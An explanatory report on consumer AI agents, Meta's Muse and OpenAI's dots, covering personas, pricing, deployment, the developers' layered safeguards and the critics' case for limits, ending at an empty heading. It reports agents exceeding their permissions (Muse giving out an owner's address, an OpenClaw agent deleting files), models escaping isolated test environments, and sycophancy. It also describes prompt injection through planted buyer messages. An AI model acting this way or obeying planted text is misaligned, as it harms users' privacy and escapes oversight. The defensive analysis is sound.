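# Safety Assurance for Consumer AI Agents: Packaging, Personas and Deployment

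## What consumer AI agents are and how they are packaged, priced and personalised

A consumer AI agent is an AI product for the general public that acts on a person's behalf. It can answer questions, but it can also send an email, fill in a form or buy a pair of shoes. Meta released an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI released agents called dots on 29 September. Users of either product can give their agent a name and a cartoon face. The agent becomes much more useful once it has access to an inbox and a payment method.

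The companies that sell such products also say they are safe. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, Meta describes the product as "safe, secure, private, and widely available". Safety assurance means the evidence and procedures, such as tests before release or an outside audit, that justify confidence in a public safety claim like this one. A developer can arrange its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can also practise post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence of harm once the product is on sale. How much assurance a product needs, and who can supply it, depends on what the product does and whose computers it runs on.

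### Assistants, companion chatbots and agents

An assistant answers a question or writes a draft, and the person decides what to do with the result. An agent carries out the task itself, inside the person's own accounts. Developers build a companion chatbot around a lasting character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes one that remembers last week's conversation, raises subjects unprompted and never quite lets a conversation end.

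These products go wrong in different ways. A bad answer from an assistant usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. A companion can do harm through conversation alone, because the user may have grown attached to it. An agent may already have sent an email by the time anyone notices the mistake.

California and New York define companion chatbots differently in law. California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in October 2025, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York's statute, in force since 5 November 2025, covers systems that retain information between sessions to personalise engagement, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. Both states exempt customer-service bots and systems marketed for efficiency. Rijo concludes that the laws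 apply to products based on their function, regardless of their marketing label.

Under the efficiency exemption, though, a product's label still seems to have some effect on how it is classified, which matters for the new agents. Muse looks like a text thread, acts on details its user mentioned once and makes unprompted suggestions. These are companion traits, but Meta presents Muse as a way of getting things done. Neither definition by itself settles whether the seller owes users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to them.

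The idea of software with a character is old. In the 1990s, Microsoft added Clippy, an animated paperclip that offered help, to its Office programs. Many users found it more annoying than helpful, as Sataua (2026) recalls in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made named voice assistants common in the 2010s. In 2017, the company Luka launched Replika, which offered a relationship with the software as the product, after Luka's founder had trained a model on a dead friend's messages.

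### One request through the layers of a product

If a user types "sell my keyboard" into Muse, seven layers of the product shape what happens next. The developer can change most of these layers independently.

The lowest layer is the model, a large neural network that receives text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Muse runs on a Meta model called Muse Spark, and dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch. A raw model has learned only to continue text plausibly. It might follow "sell my keyboard" with a price, the next line of a classified advertisement or a complaint about the keyboard.

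To make this usable, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a computer can mark, until the model treats the words as a request and starts on the job. Ratings can also teach the model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the owner says a worn keyboard must be worth $300, a sycophantic model agrees, and the keyboard doesn't sell because the price is too high.

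The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message, typically covering which tools the model has, what tone to take and what to refuse. Users do not normally see it, but many products let them add their own preferences. The Decoder's *OpenAI extends ChatGPT with a "traits" field for more personalized chats* describes one such setting, a box where users enter the characteristics, communication style and rules they want from the chatbot.

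Because a model does not by itself retain past conversations, the product keeps a memory, usually a store of notes about the user, and inserts the relevant notes into the model's input. According to Meta, Muse can turn a recipe video that a person saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and the person can tell it to forget specific things. In the keyboard example, memory may supply the year of purchase and the owner's preference for buyers who collect in person, and it may also hold the owner's home address.

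To act outside the product, the model needs tools, which are programs it can run by writing a command, and accounts in which to use them. The user decides which accounts to connect and can, for example, let Muse read mail but not send it. OpenAI's dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

The model then works in a loop. It writes a command, such as one to open a page of similar keyboards. Software runs the command and returns the page's contents as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. Muse can compare prices, fill in the listing form and negotiate with buyers this way, while a separate system called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet.

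The loop is vulnerable because text from strangers reaches the model alongside the user's own instructions. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. For example, a buyer might agree to take the keyboard and add that any assistant handling the sale should accept $5 and send him the pickup address, and the agent might comply. Agents can also make this sort of mistake without an attacker. TechSpot mentions an incident in which Muse, without permission, gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited them over, and nothing in the account suggests a planted instruction.

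One common protection is the approval request, a message asking the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. For the keyboard, it might read "Post this listing at $60, collection only?" Meta says Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It doesn't ask again before lower-risk steps that the user has already authorised.

The persona is the name, character, tone, voice and appearance through which the company presents the model to users. After selling a keyboard, one agent might announce in a bouncy voice that the keyboard has found a new home, while another might report "Sold, $55, collection Thursday." Much of a persona is usually text given to the model, and the rest is graphics and a synthetic voice. A setting that looks cosmetic can therefore be part of the input to the model that decides whether to accept an offer,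 and only experiments can show whether it changes the decision.

The outermost layer is the app or device. Muse users can reach their agent through its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. A laptop shows the whole listing, with photographs and delivery terms, next to the request for approval. A small wearable screen can show much less, so the user has less information when deciding whether to approve the same request.

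### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on iPhones, Android phones and the web. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions help cover the heaviest users' computing costs. Muse carried no advertising at launch, but Wang said Meta was exploring commerce as a source of revenue.

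On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told financial analysts that the company would charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The fee would give Meta a financial interest in where its users' agents shop. Shopping was already the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of more than $200. Zuckerberg said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps, and that he expected Muse to bring in more.

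The number of Muse users depends on how "user" is defined. Zuckerberg said that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, and that a quarter of them used it daily. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reported estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Muse had 10.2 million American downloads, had passed ten million within 40 days of launch, and had a seven-day retention rate of 30%. Meta supported the downloads with heavy promotion, devoting 39% of its October advertising spending to Muse by Sensor Tower's estimate.

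The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when more than three million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than four million were using it in some way. A quarter of ten million is 2.5 million people a day, so either most weekly users return every day or, more probably, the weekly count is older than the daily one. Either way, Muse probably had well below ten million regular users in the autumn. Even so, a failure affecting one in ten thousand of the four million weekly users would reach 400 people.

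Users could name their agent, create an avatar for it and adjust how it communicates from the first day. The mascot, Jolly, came later. It is a fuzzy figure with rosy cheeks that users can customise, and Wang has posted jokes about it on the social network X. Spotify and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services work with Muse. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and persistently criticises the AI industry, told Sataua that the character is "entirely marketing".

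Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket device with its own 5G connection and a touchscreen of about two inches that mainly displays the mascot, Jolly, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). Hahn (2026), in *Meta debuts Tamagotchi-style "charm" housing an AI agent*, compared it to an Apple Watch with a small lanyard in place of the strap. Alan Dye, formerly Apple's head of design, leads the team that produced it. *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta opened orders on 1 December for a launch on 3 December, and that buyers had to order through their agent. The price includes a year of cellular service. Owners press a button to speak to the agent, and Meta invites them to choose its "name, look and voice".

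### Dots

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the product as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reports that each user had one dot at first, though OpenAI expects people to run teams of them eventually.

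OpenAI moved toward this design in steps. Its ChatGPT agent of July 2025 had a virtual computer and was designed to ask permission before "actions of consequence" (MacRumors, 2025). In July 2026 the company added ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs that can run on a schedule while the user follows its progress and approves important actions, as OpenAI (2026) told business customers.

OpenAI first offered dots to its heaviest users, whereas Meta began with a free product for the mass market. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company limited dots at launch to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait, and large organisations could switch on a test version. An individual therefore needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December the company extended dots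 to the $20 Plus plan and to the European countries it had left out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Plus, Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium as the eligible plans, and adds that Enterprise customers now have dots by default.

Computing costs explain much of this order. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI had called dots "compute-heavy" and had tied a wider release to gains in efficiency. One of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in the company's own evaluation. The delay also gave OpenAI two months with a smaller group of paying adult users before the wider release. The company said it used that time to make dots more reliable and more capable, which does not establish that they are safe.

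A dot can watch an internet bill for price rises or check apartment listings against a budget. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in the United States it can also pay for goods through ChatGPT Wallet, with the user approving every purchase. Since late October some American users have been able to text their dot, which also sends them messages unprompted.

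The characters are optional, and users can start without choosing a name either. OpenAI's designers worked with outside partners on a system of shapes, colours and accessories, such as berets, bow ties and glasses, and drew on Codex Pets, an earlier feature of the company's coding tool. Sataua also reports that names and looks vary partly to help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that small animations show when an agent is busy.

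### What the products cost and what users can choose

| Product | Price to the user | Source of revenue | Minimum age | Persona choices | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free; $20 or $100 a month | Subscriptions; planned fees from businesses on sales | None named in the launch announcement | Name, avatar, voice, communication style; Jolly | A cloud computer for each user |
| Dots | Part of ChatGPT Plus ($20 a month), Pro (from $100) and Business plans | Subscriptions | 18 at launch | Name; optional character with accessories | A cloud computer for each dot; the user's laptop if the user allows it |
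| ChatGPT | Free; Plus at $20; Pro at $100, $200 or $500 | Subscriptions; advertising tests from February 2026 | 13 | Traits, style and voice | OpenAI's servers, through an app |
| Character.AI (companion chatbots) | Free; $9.99 a month | Subscriptions, which only a small share of users in this category buy | 18 for open-ended chat, since November 2025 | More than 18 million characters made by users | The company's servers, through an app |

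In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, at $19.99 a month or at no extra charge for Prime members. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added companion chatbots to its general assistant, Grok, in the form of animated characters that included an anime-style woman called Ani. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated face called Mico that October.

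Google and Anthropic sell subscriptions to Gemini and Claude. Anthropic has required Claude users to be at least 18, while Google began opening Gemini in 2025 to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Siri comes with Apple's devices, and Fried judged in September 2026 that Apple's AI "isn't really at the agent stage", even after a recent overhaul of Siri.

Launch terms in this market go out of date quickly. On a single day in September 2026, OpenAI introduced its $500 plan and reopened the $200 plan to new subscribers. Minimum ages have little effect without age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.

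Voices are becoming a larger part of what users can choose. In October 2026 OpenAI added voice options to ChatGPT for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, along with an English voice called Bubbie. Companion apps go further, because customers come for the character. Rijo cites court documents from 2024 on Character.AI's human-like cues, which included typing indicators, pauses that imitate someone writing a message, and an "um" or "uh" in speech. These cues make the output seem more like a person's but don't improve the quality of the answer.

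The companion business is small relative to the attention it gets, but it is growing fast. The research firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning money in mid-2025. Consumers had spent a total of $221 million on them, and the top tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue. In the first half of 2026, romantic and adult companions alone brought in $162.8 million. Fewer than 5% of users in the category pay for a subscription, which Rijo thinks makes the pressure to carry advertising permanent.

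### Where the agent runs and who controls it

In a plain chat app, the model runs on the company's servers and does nothing between messages unless the user has scheduled a task. The company can replace the model for everyone at once. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began moving all ChatGPT users to a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and let paying customers keep an older one for three months. The company can also monitor conversations within the limits of its privacy terms. The user can normally stop the model by closing the app.

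Closing the app does not stop Muse or a dot, because each works on its own cloud computer. The user has to remove the task or disconnect the account. Meta provides a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and a dot's profile page shows its current, background and finished tasks. Users can also inspect a dot's computer. The company controls updates and can change the model while the name and face stay the same. In November OpenAI began to route dots' tasks among several models to save computing power, so a user who has learned to trust a dot may be dealing with different models from one task to the next.

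Who else can see inside a cloud computer depends on how the company designs it. Meta can by default use people's queries to Muse, although users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. It has announced a version for later in 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key, so Meta cannot see the contents. This would improve privacy but limit post-market monitoring, because a company that cannot read what an agent did will find it harder to learn that the agent caused harm. Other firms may also handle some of the traffic. For example, OpenAI uses a messaging provider called Linq to carry texts between users and their dots.

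Outside services can also block agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, saying the agent did not identify itself properly, and the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

A browser agent works inside the browser on the user's own computer, often on sites where the user has already signed in. Anthropic began testing one in August 2025 as an extension for Google Chrome. The user can watch the pages change and close the window. The company updates the extension and the model behind it, and receives the contents of the pages the agent reads because the model needs them to work.

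Users take on the most control when the agent runs on their own machine, as OpenClaw does. The user installs it, sets its permissions and decides when to update it, and no company can repair or switch off every copy. If the model runs elsewhere, its supplier can cut off access to it, but files on the user's machine remain exposed until then. Axios reported that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted a widely shared account of an OpenClaw agent that deleted files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email. The distinction between local and cloud agents is not firm, because the owner of a dot can also give it access to a laptop.

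Wearables bring the agent into rooms where other people are present. The Muse Charm takes notes as well as following instructions, so it may record people who never agreed to Meta's terms. Tsai (2026), in *Muse Charm*, quotes a MacRumors report that voice is the main control and that pressing a button on the side activates the AI. The owner decides when to press the button, but Meta runs and updates the agent. Talking toys that rely on a remote model work in much the same way, except that a child talks to the toy while a parent holds the account and may be in another room. The maker of any such device also decides how long it keeps working. Humane, a start-up, discontinued its wearable assistant, the Ai Pin, in February 2025 and shut down the servers behind it, so the pins customers had bought lost most of their functions.

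## The developers' case for safeguards built into the product

The company that runs an agent's computer can see what the agent is trying to do, stop an action before it affects anything outside the machine, and fix a fault for every customer on the same day. Meta and OpenAI base their safety claims on this advantage over outside testers and regulators, who can do none of these things. They train the model to behave well, confine it to a workspace, check its actions, give users controls, and fix faults once the product is in use.

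Meta and OpenAI both use safeguards beyond the model itself. On launch day, Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent "can and will still make mistakes". Meta's engineers therefore assumed that an attacker may already have misled the model, and designed the rest of the system to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar approach, "defense in depth", which runs from a model's training to its release.

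Layered safeguards can work well even when no single layer is especially good. Suppose a model follows only one in every 100 planted instructions, and a separate check blocks nine in ten of those. Only one attack in 1,000 then succeeds. This calculation holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the check is also a language model and the same wording gets past both, the check adds little.

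### The trained model

Good training prevents mistakes that later checks would miss. If a seller tells Muse to "get rid of the keyboard" and the model takes this to mean giving it away, every step that follows may be properly authorised and still wrong.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes a change in how the company trains for safety. Its earlier models learned to handle scenarios one at a time, such as by refusing or by pointing the person to a trusted source. This worked but was hard to scale. For Muse Spark, Meta turned its guidelines into testable principles and also trained the model on the reasons behind them, hoping it would better handle unforeseen situations. For example, the reason for a rule against putting a home address in a public listing also applies to sending the address to a stranger in a private message, which the rule itself doesn't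 cover. Sheasha adds that Meta trained the model specifically for agent work, including tool use, long series of instructions and awareness of prompt injection.

Meta tested Muse Spark on thousands of scenarios before its release in April 2026. One of its tools was PropensityBench. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes it as a joint product of the university's researchers and Scale AI. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. Although the test came partly from outside Meta, the company ran the evaluation itself.

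According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model had low rates of deception and complied with fewer requests for help with cyberattacks than its peers did. The report also describes it as susceptible to "adaptive jailbreak and prompt injection attacks in agentic settings", which include an agent working in someone's inbox. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model past its restrictions, and an adaptive attacker keeps changing the wording until something works. The report supported putting Muse Spark into Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which was a narrower decision than releasing an agent. Muse came five months later, with tools and accounts that let a bad output do more harm.

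OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", meaning roughly the one that best does what people intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classes it as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The model behind a dot that checks apartment listings had this ability at launch, though the task doesn't require it.

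In the months before dots appeared, OpenAI's models had also broken out of isolated test environments and then into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Wright (2026), in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, sees the cuddly design of dots as an attempt to give the technology a friendlier image after those reports. The incidents support the developers' view that training needs other safeguards around it, but they also weaken confidence in one of those safeguards, isolated testing.

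### How Muse limits what its agent can do

Each Muse account has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that keeps its files and programs separate from everyone else's. Meta calls it Muse Secure VM, and the phone app connects to it directly. If an attacker takes over one person's agent, the separation should keep the attacker out of other people's agents.

There is a second division inside the machine. The agent works in what Sheasha calls a runtime cell, along with the user's working files, the tools and the program that runs the model's commands. Meta expects trouble in this cell because web pages and strangers' emails arrive there. The stored credentials and the safety software are kept outside the cell, where software with full administrator rights inside it has only an ordinary user's rights.

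Suppose that a buyer's message about the keyboard contains hidden text telling any agent that reads it to forward the seller's recent emails to an unknown address. Muse's safeguards would meet the attack in this order:

1. A separate set of models and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, inspects what goes into the main model and what comes out. It may recognise the planted instruction.
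2. If it doesn't, and the model obeys, the model writes a command to send the emails. The command has to pass Sentinel, which runs outside the cell and which the agent cannot override.
3. Sentinel looks for a policy that already permits the action. If it finds none, the user receives a request to approve or refuse, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains.
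4. If the action goes ahead, Sentinel supplies the credential. The agent never holds the real access token, the string of characters that proves its right to use the account, because Sentinel swaps it in as the request leaves the machine.
5. The action appears in the activity record, where the user can find it later.

David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, has said that approval requests go straight to the user without passing through the model. This matters because, if the model wrote the request, a planted instruction could make it describe forwarding private emails as a question about delivery.

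Meta treats payments similarly. The payment service Link issues a single-use card number, so the real card details stay hidden. An attacker who obtained everything the model can read should therefore find no reusable password or card number. Meta says Link also covers damaged or lost goods on eligible purchases.

The design protects credentials better against theft than against misuse. An agent with permission to send email can send a damaging message without seeing the password. Sentinel's policies have the same weakness. A user who authorises messages to buyers may also be authorising a message that tells a buyer too much. In the Marketplace incident, the harm came from what Muse disclosed.

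Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, had already advised developers to give an agent no more than two of three properties in a single session: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three should not work without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Muse has all three whenever it reads a buyer's message, knows where the owner lives and can reply, so by Meta's own rule its safety depends on how reliable Sentinel and the approval requests are.

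### How dots sign in, follow rules and stop

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of safeguards: a model built to understand what people mean, a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, rules the user sets, and a separate check before the dot acts.

Since 2 December a dot has been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) sets out the steps from OpenAI's help pages. With the password manager 1Password, the dot asks to sign in, and the user chooses the saved login, checks the website's address and approves the request. The password does not reach the model. OpenAI warns that this protection doesn't cover passwords pasted into the chat.

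After that approval, the dot stays signed in until the site ends the session or the user clears the cookies in the dot's browser, so it may return many times on a single approval. This makes a dot much more convenient, but it also makes "with your approval" a less accurate description of later visits than of the first.

Custom Rules let the user set preferences for how the dot acts. A separate setting controls which websites it may open. With "Always ask" selected, the dot asks permission before opening each new site. OpenAI advises against "Always allow". These controls suit people who know in advance where an agent is likely to go wrong, which most buyers of a new kind of product don't. Tom's Guide, for example, has already published advice for them in *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*.

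Some limits apply whatever the user prefers. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making bookings as well as purchases. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and Wright reports that OpenAI trained dots not to do these themselves. A trained refusal is usually reliable but may fail under a clever enough attack, so the separate check before each action has to catch the exceptions. OpenAI says that its defences against malicious instructions, taken as a whole, "do not eliminate" the risk.

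The Activity view lists each step the dot has taken, and the user can pause or delete the dot from its profile. Like Muse's record, the view helps only people who look at it. Xcelcor recommends checking it once a week, which is frequent enough to notice an unwanted subscription but too late to stop an email.

### What release teaches

A company can test a workspace or a sign-in form before launch, but the developers argue that some hazards show up only when the public uses a product. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that assessing models before and after release helps it better understand hazards as they emerge in real use. Meta likewise writes of its own tests that "no evaluation is exhaustive", and it monitors live traffic with automated systems.

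Much of this argument rests on rare mistakes, which laboratory trials can easily miss. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once. If 2.5 million people a day, roughly Muse's daily use in October, each gave the agent one task, the mistake would happen about 25 times a day. The variety of real use is just as hard to reproduce. The 4,000 apps that dots can connect to make about eight million possible pairs, and no laboratory will test them all. Criminals also have more reason to attack an agent once there is real money to steal.

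Meta's employees had used Muse since early 2026, before its public release, and Sheasha admits that giving it their inboxes and calendars and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". The company hardened the product against problems that came up in this internal use, in simulated attacks and in a private bug bounty, a scheme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws.

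On launch day Meta opened the bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Sums this large give researchers a good reason to report a flaw instead of selling it. They also suggest that Meta considers a successful attack on a single user both possible and important. However, a bounty does not measure how often an agent fails, because few reports may mean few flaws or few people looking. A bounty for security flaws is also a poor way to collect ordinary misunderstandings that involve no attack.

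In November 2026, OpenAI announced improvements to its bug bounty and a security exercise in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

The best example of correction after release is a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the National Security Agency, published a way to take over the agent (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Malicious software already running on the Mac could change an undocumented setting that controlled where the app sent speech for transcription. The app would then send its authentication token to the attacker, who could use it to control the agent. Wardle demonstrated this by obtaining the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

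Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. Singleton replied that the flaw required access to the Mac and was not a remote attack. Wardle pointed out that a criminal could get that access by tricking someone into pasting a command. Both are right. The flaw did not defeat the protections on Meta's cloud computers.

To the developers, the system worked as intended, because an outsider found a fault and the company fixed it centrally before any known harm. But the fault was an undocumented setting left in a finished product, which a careful review could have found before release, so it is a poor example of something developers can learn only through wide use. It was also unusually easy to repair. Meta could delete the setting in a day, whereas both companies say they have reduced the risk of prompt injection but not removed it.

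Lessons from release may not last, either. In its discussion of safety, OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful "but not definitive" for later ones. A company that changes the model behind an agent every few months has to relearn some of those lessons.

The argument also gives little guidance on how many people should take part in the learning. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that Meta restricted Muse to adults in the United States, but within 13 days the app had 2.5 million downloads. Common faults should show up among a few hundred thousand users, so learning through release is a better argument for OpenAI's gradual rollout than for a mass launch. In either case, the faults harm customers before the developer can fix them, and better privacy in the next version does not help the man whose address Muse gave away.

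### What the companies claim and what they have published

Meta says in its launch announcement that Muse has protections "that no other agent provides", and it supports this claim by describing the design. Experts can look for gaps in the description, but it cannot show that the software works as described. Test results show how a model behaved, but only in the cases the testers chose. An outside review adds the judgment of people who aren't selling the product, and Meta's announcement doesn't cite one.

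| Claim in the company's words | Product | Published support | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe, secure, private" | Muse | Design description; Meta's tests of Muse Spark; open bug bounty | Meta found the model susceptible to prompt injection |
| "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" | Muse | Design description | The agent can still use the accounts |
| "complete audit trail" | Muse | A record that the user can inspect | Helps only if the user reads it |
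| "not even Meta can access it" | Muse Confidential VM | Announcement of a future version | Does not apply to Muse as launched |
| "You're always in control" | Dots | Description of permissions, action review and approvals | One approved sign-in lasts for the whole session |
| "Your password isn't shown to the AI model" | Dots, with 1Password | Design description | Xcelcor notes that pasted passwords have no such protection |
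| "you're in control of your data" | ChatGPT | Description of privacy settings; company-wide certifications | Users cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories |

The claims about passwords are the strongest in the table because they are narrow. A researcher could disprove one of them by finding a password in the model's input. The claims "safe" and "always in control" are much harder to disprove because neither company has said what rate of unwanted actions would make them false.

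OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* makes the promise in the last row for ChatGPT as a whole, but a general promise may not fully hold for a particular product. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has. Unless the user turns off one setting, OpenAI can train its models on the user's chats, the dot's actions and data from connected apps.

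OpenAI also lists security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For these, outside auditors examine a company's controls, such as who may open customers' files. The audits provide evidence about how a company manages data, but not about whether an agent will misread a request and send a file to the wrong person. In November 2026 OpenAI also invited outside assessors to examine its models and safeguards.

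OpenAI reported in its system card for ChatGPT agent, the 2025 forerunner of dots, that the agent matched its o3 model on a standard set of tests for unsafe content. OpenAI also added a harder set based on conversations like those of real users. Other models graded the answers. The tests measure whether a reply breaks OpenAI's content policy, not whether an agent makes mistakes such as booking the wrong flight.

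OpenAI has accepted a stricter standard in principle for training its models. The day before dots appeared, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft. A safety case for a consumer product ought to be easier to write, because the product has users and a list of permitted actions.

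In October, Meta called Muse Wonder, a model for agents, "our most aligned model to date" and promised a fuller safety report "soon". *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model card, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of human control. Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but with them it rated the remaining risk in every category as moderate or lower. It also acknowledged inaccurate answers and errors in multi-step reasoning, which users are far more likely to encounter than biological misuse, and recommended that a person confirm any irreversible action.

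"Private" needs the most qualification of all Meta's words. At launch, it meant private from other users, while privacy from Meta itself relied on the company's promises. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's machine, but Singleton told Wired that the company could technically do so. Some data leaves the machine so that the model can process it and Meta can see how the product is performing. Meta may also train its models on people's interactions unless they opt out, though it says that it does not share conversations or the contents of the machine with its advertising systems. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that the advertised features worried some privacy experts.

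The planned Confidential VM would replace that promise with a technical barrier. Each machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware designed to keep even the operator from reading the data inside. The user would hold the key. The model's servers would need similar protection, because at launch Muse had to send them data from the machine.

Meta has built a similar system before. WhatsApp's Private Inference uses trusted execution environments to summarise encrypted messages with AI and, like the Confidential VM, was designed to keep Meta from reading people's messages. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reported that its audit before launch had found several flaws that compromised the feature's privacy, so the version it examined did not provide that protection.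 Meta fixed all the flaws, and the audit is public. A published audit of the Confidential VM would be better evidence for the privacy of Muse than anything Meta has yet offered.

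## The case for limiting persona design and imposing a duty of care

Safeguards for passwords and payments do not respond when a lonely user talks to an agent until two in the morning, night after night. The agent leaks no data and makes no purchases, and each reply may look harmless on its own. Child-safety and consumer groups argue that the hazard is the design of a character that remembers the user, claims to have feelings, sends the first message and makes it hard to say goodbye. They want limits on such features and a legal duty of care for the companies that build them.

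### Fairplay's complaint about mascots

Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, issued a statement on 30 September 2026, the day after OpenAI introduced dots. Its executive director, Josh Golin, called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection regulator, and state attorneys general to investigate whether the two companies were "deliberately trying to get kids hooked" on agents from early childhood (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*).

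The companies use their characters heavily in publicity. InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a life-size Jolly dancing with guests at Meta's September conference and appearing on billboards and in television advertisements. OpenAI presented its dots as brightly coloured characters called Iggy, Felipe, Jojo, Todd and Alfred.

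"Deliberately" is the hard part of the complaint to prove. Both companies limited their agents to adults at launch, and adults like cute characters too. Allen Adamson, a branding consultant quoted in the same article, suggests a different motive, since people find it hard to fear something cute. In a survey of 1,300 consumers for the Journal, more than half agreed that AI poses an existential threat to society, so the companies have many worried adults to reassure. Better evidence of intent would be the companies' own research on how children respond to the characters, or records of where they advertised. Only the companies have this material, which is a good reason to ask for an investigation.

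A mascot can attract children even if no one intended it to. In 1997 the FTC accused the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds of harming children with its cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, although the company said it was advertising to adults. In 1998 a settlement between tobacco companies and the states banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. The comparison with agents is limited because cigarettes harm whoever smokes them, while Fairplay still has to show how an agent affects a child who likes its mascot.

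### Why content filters leave the hazard in place

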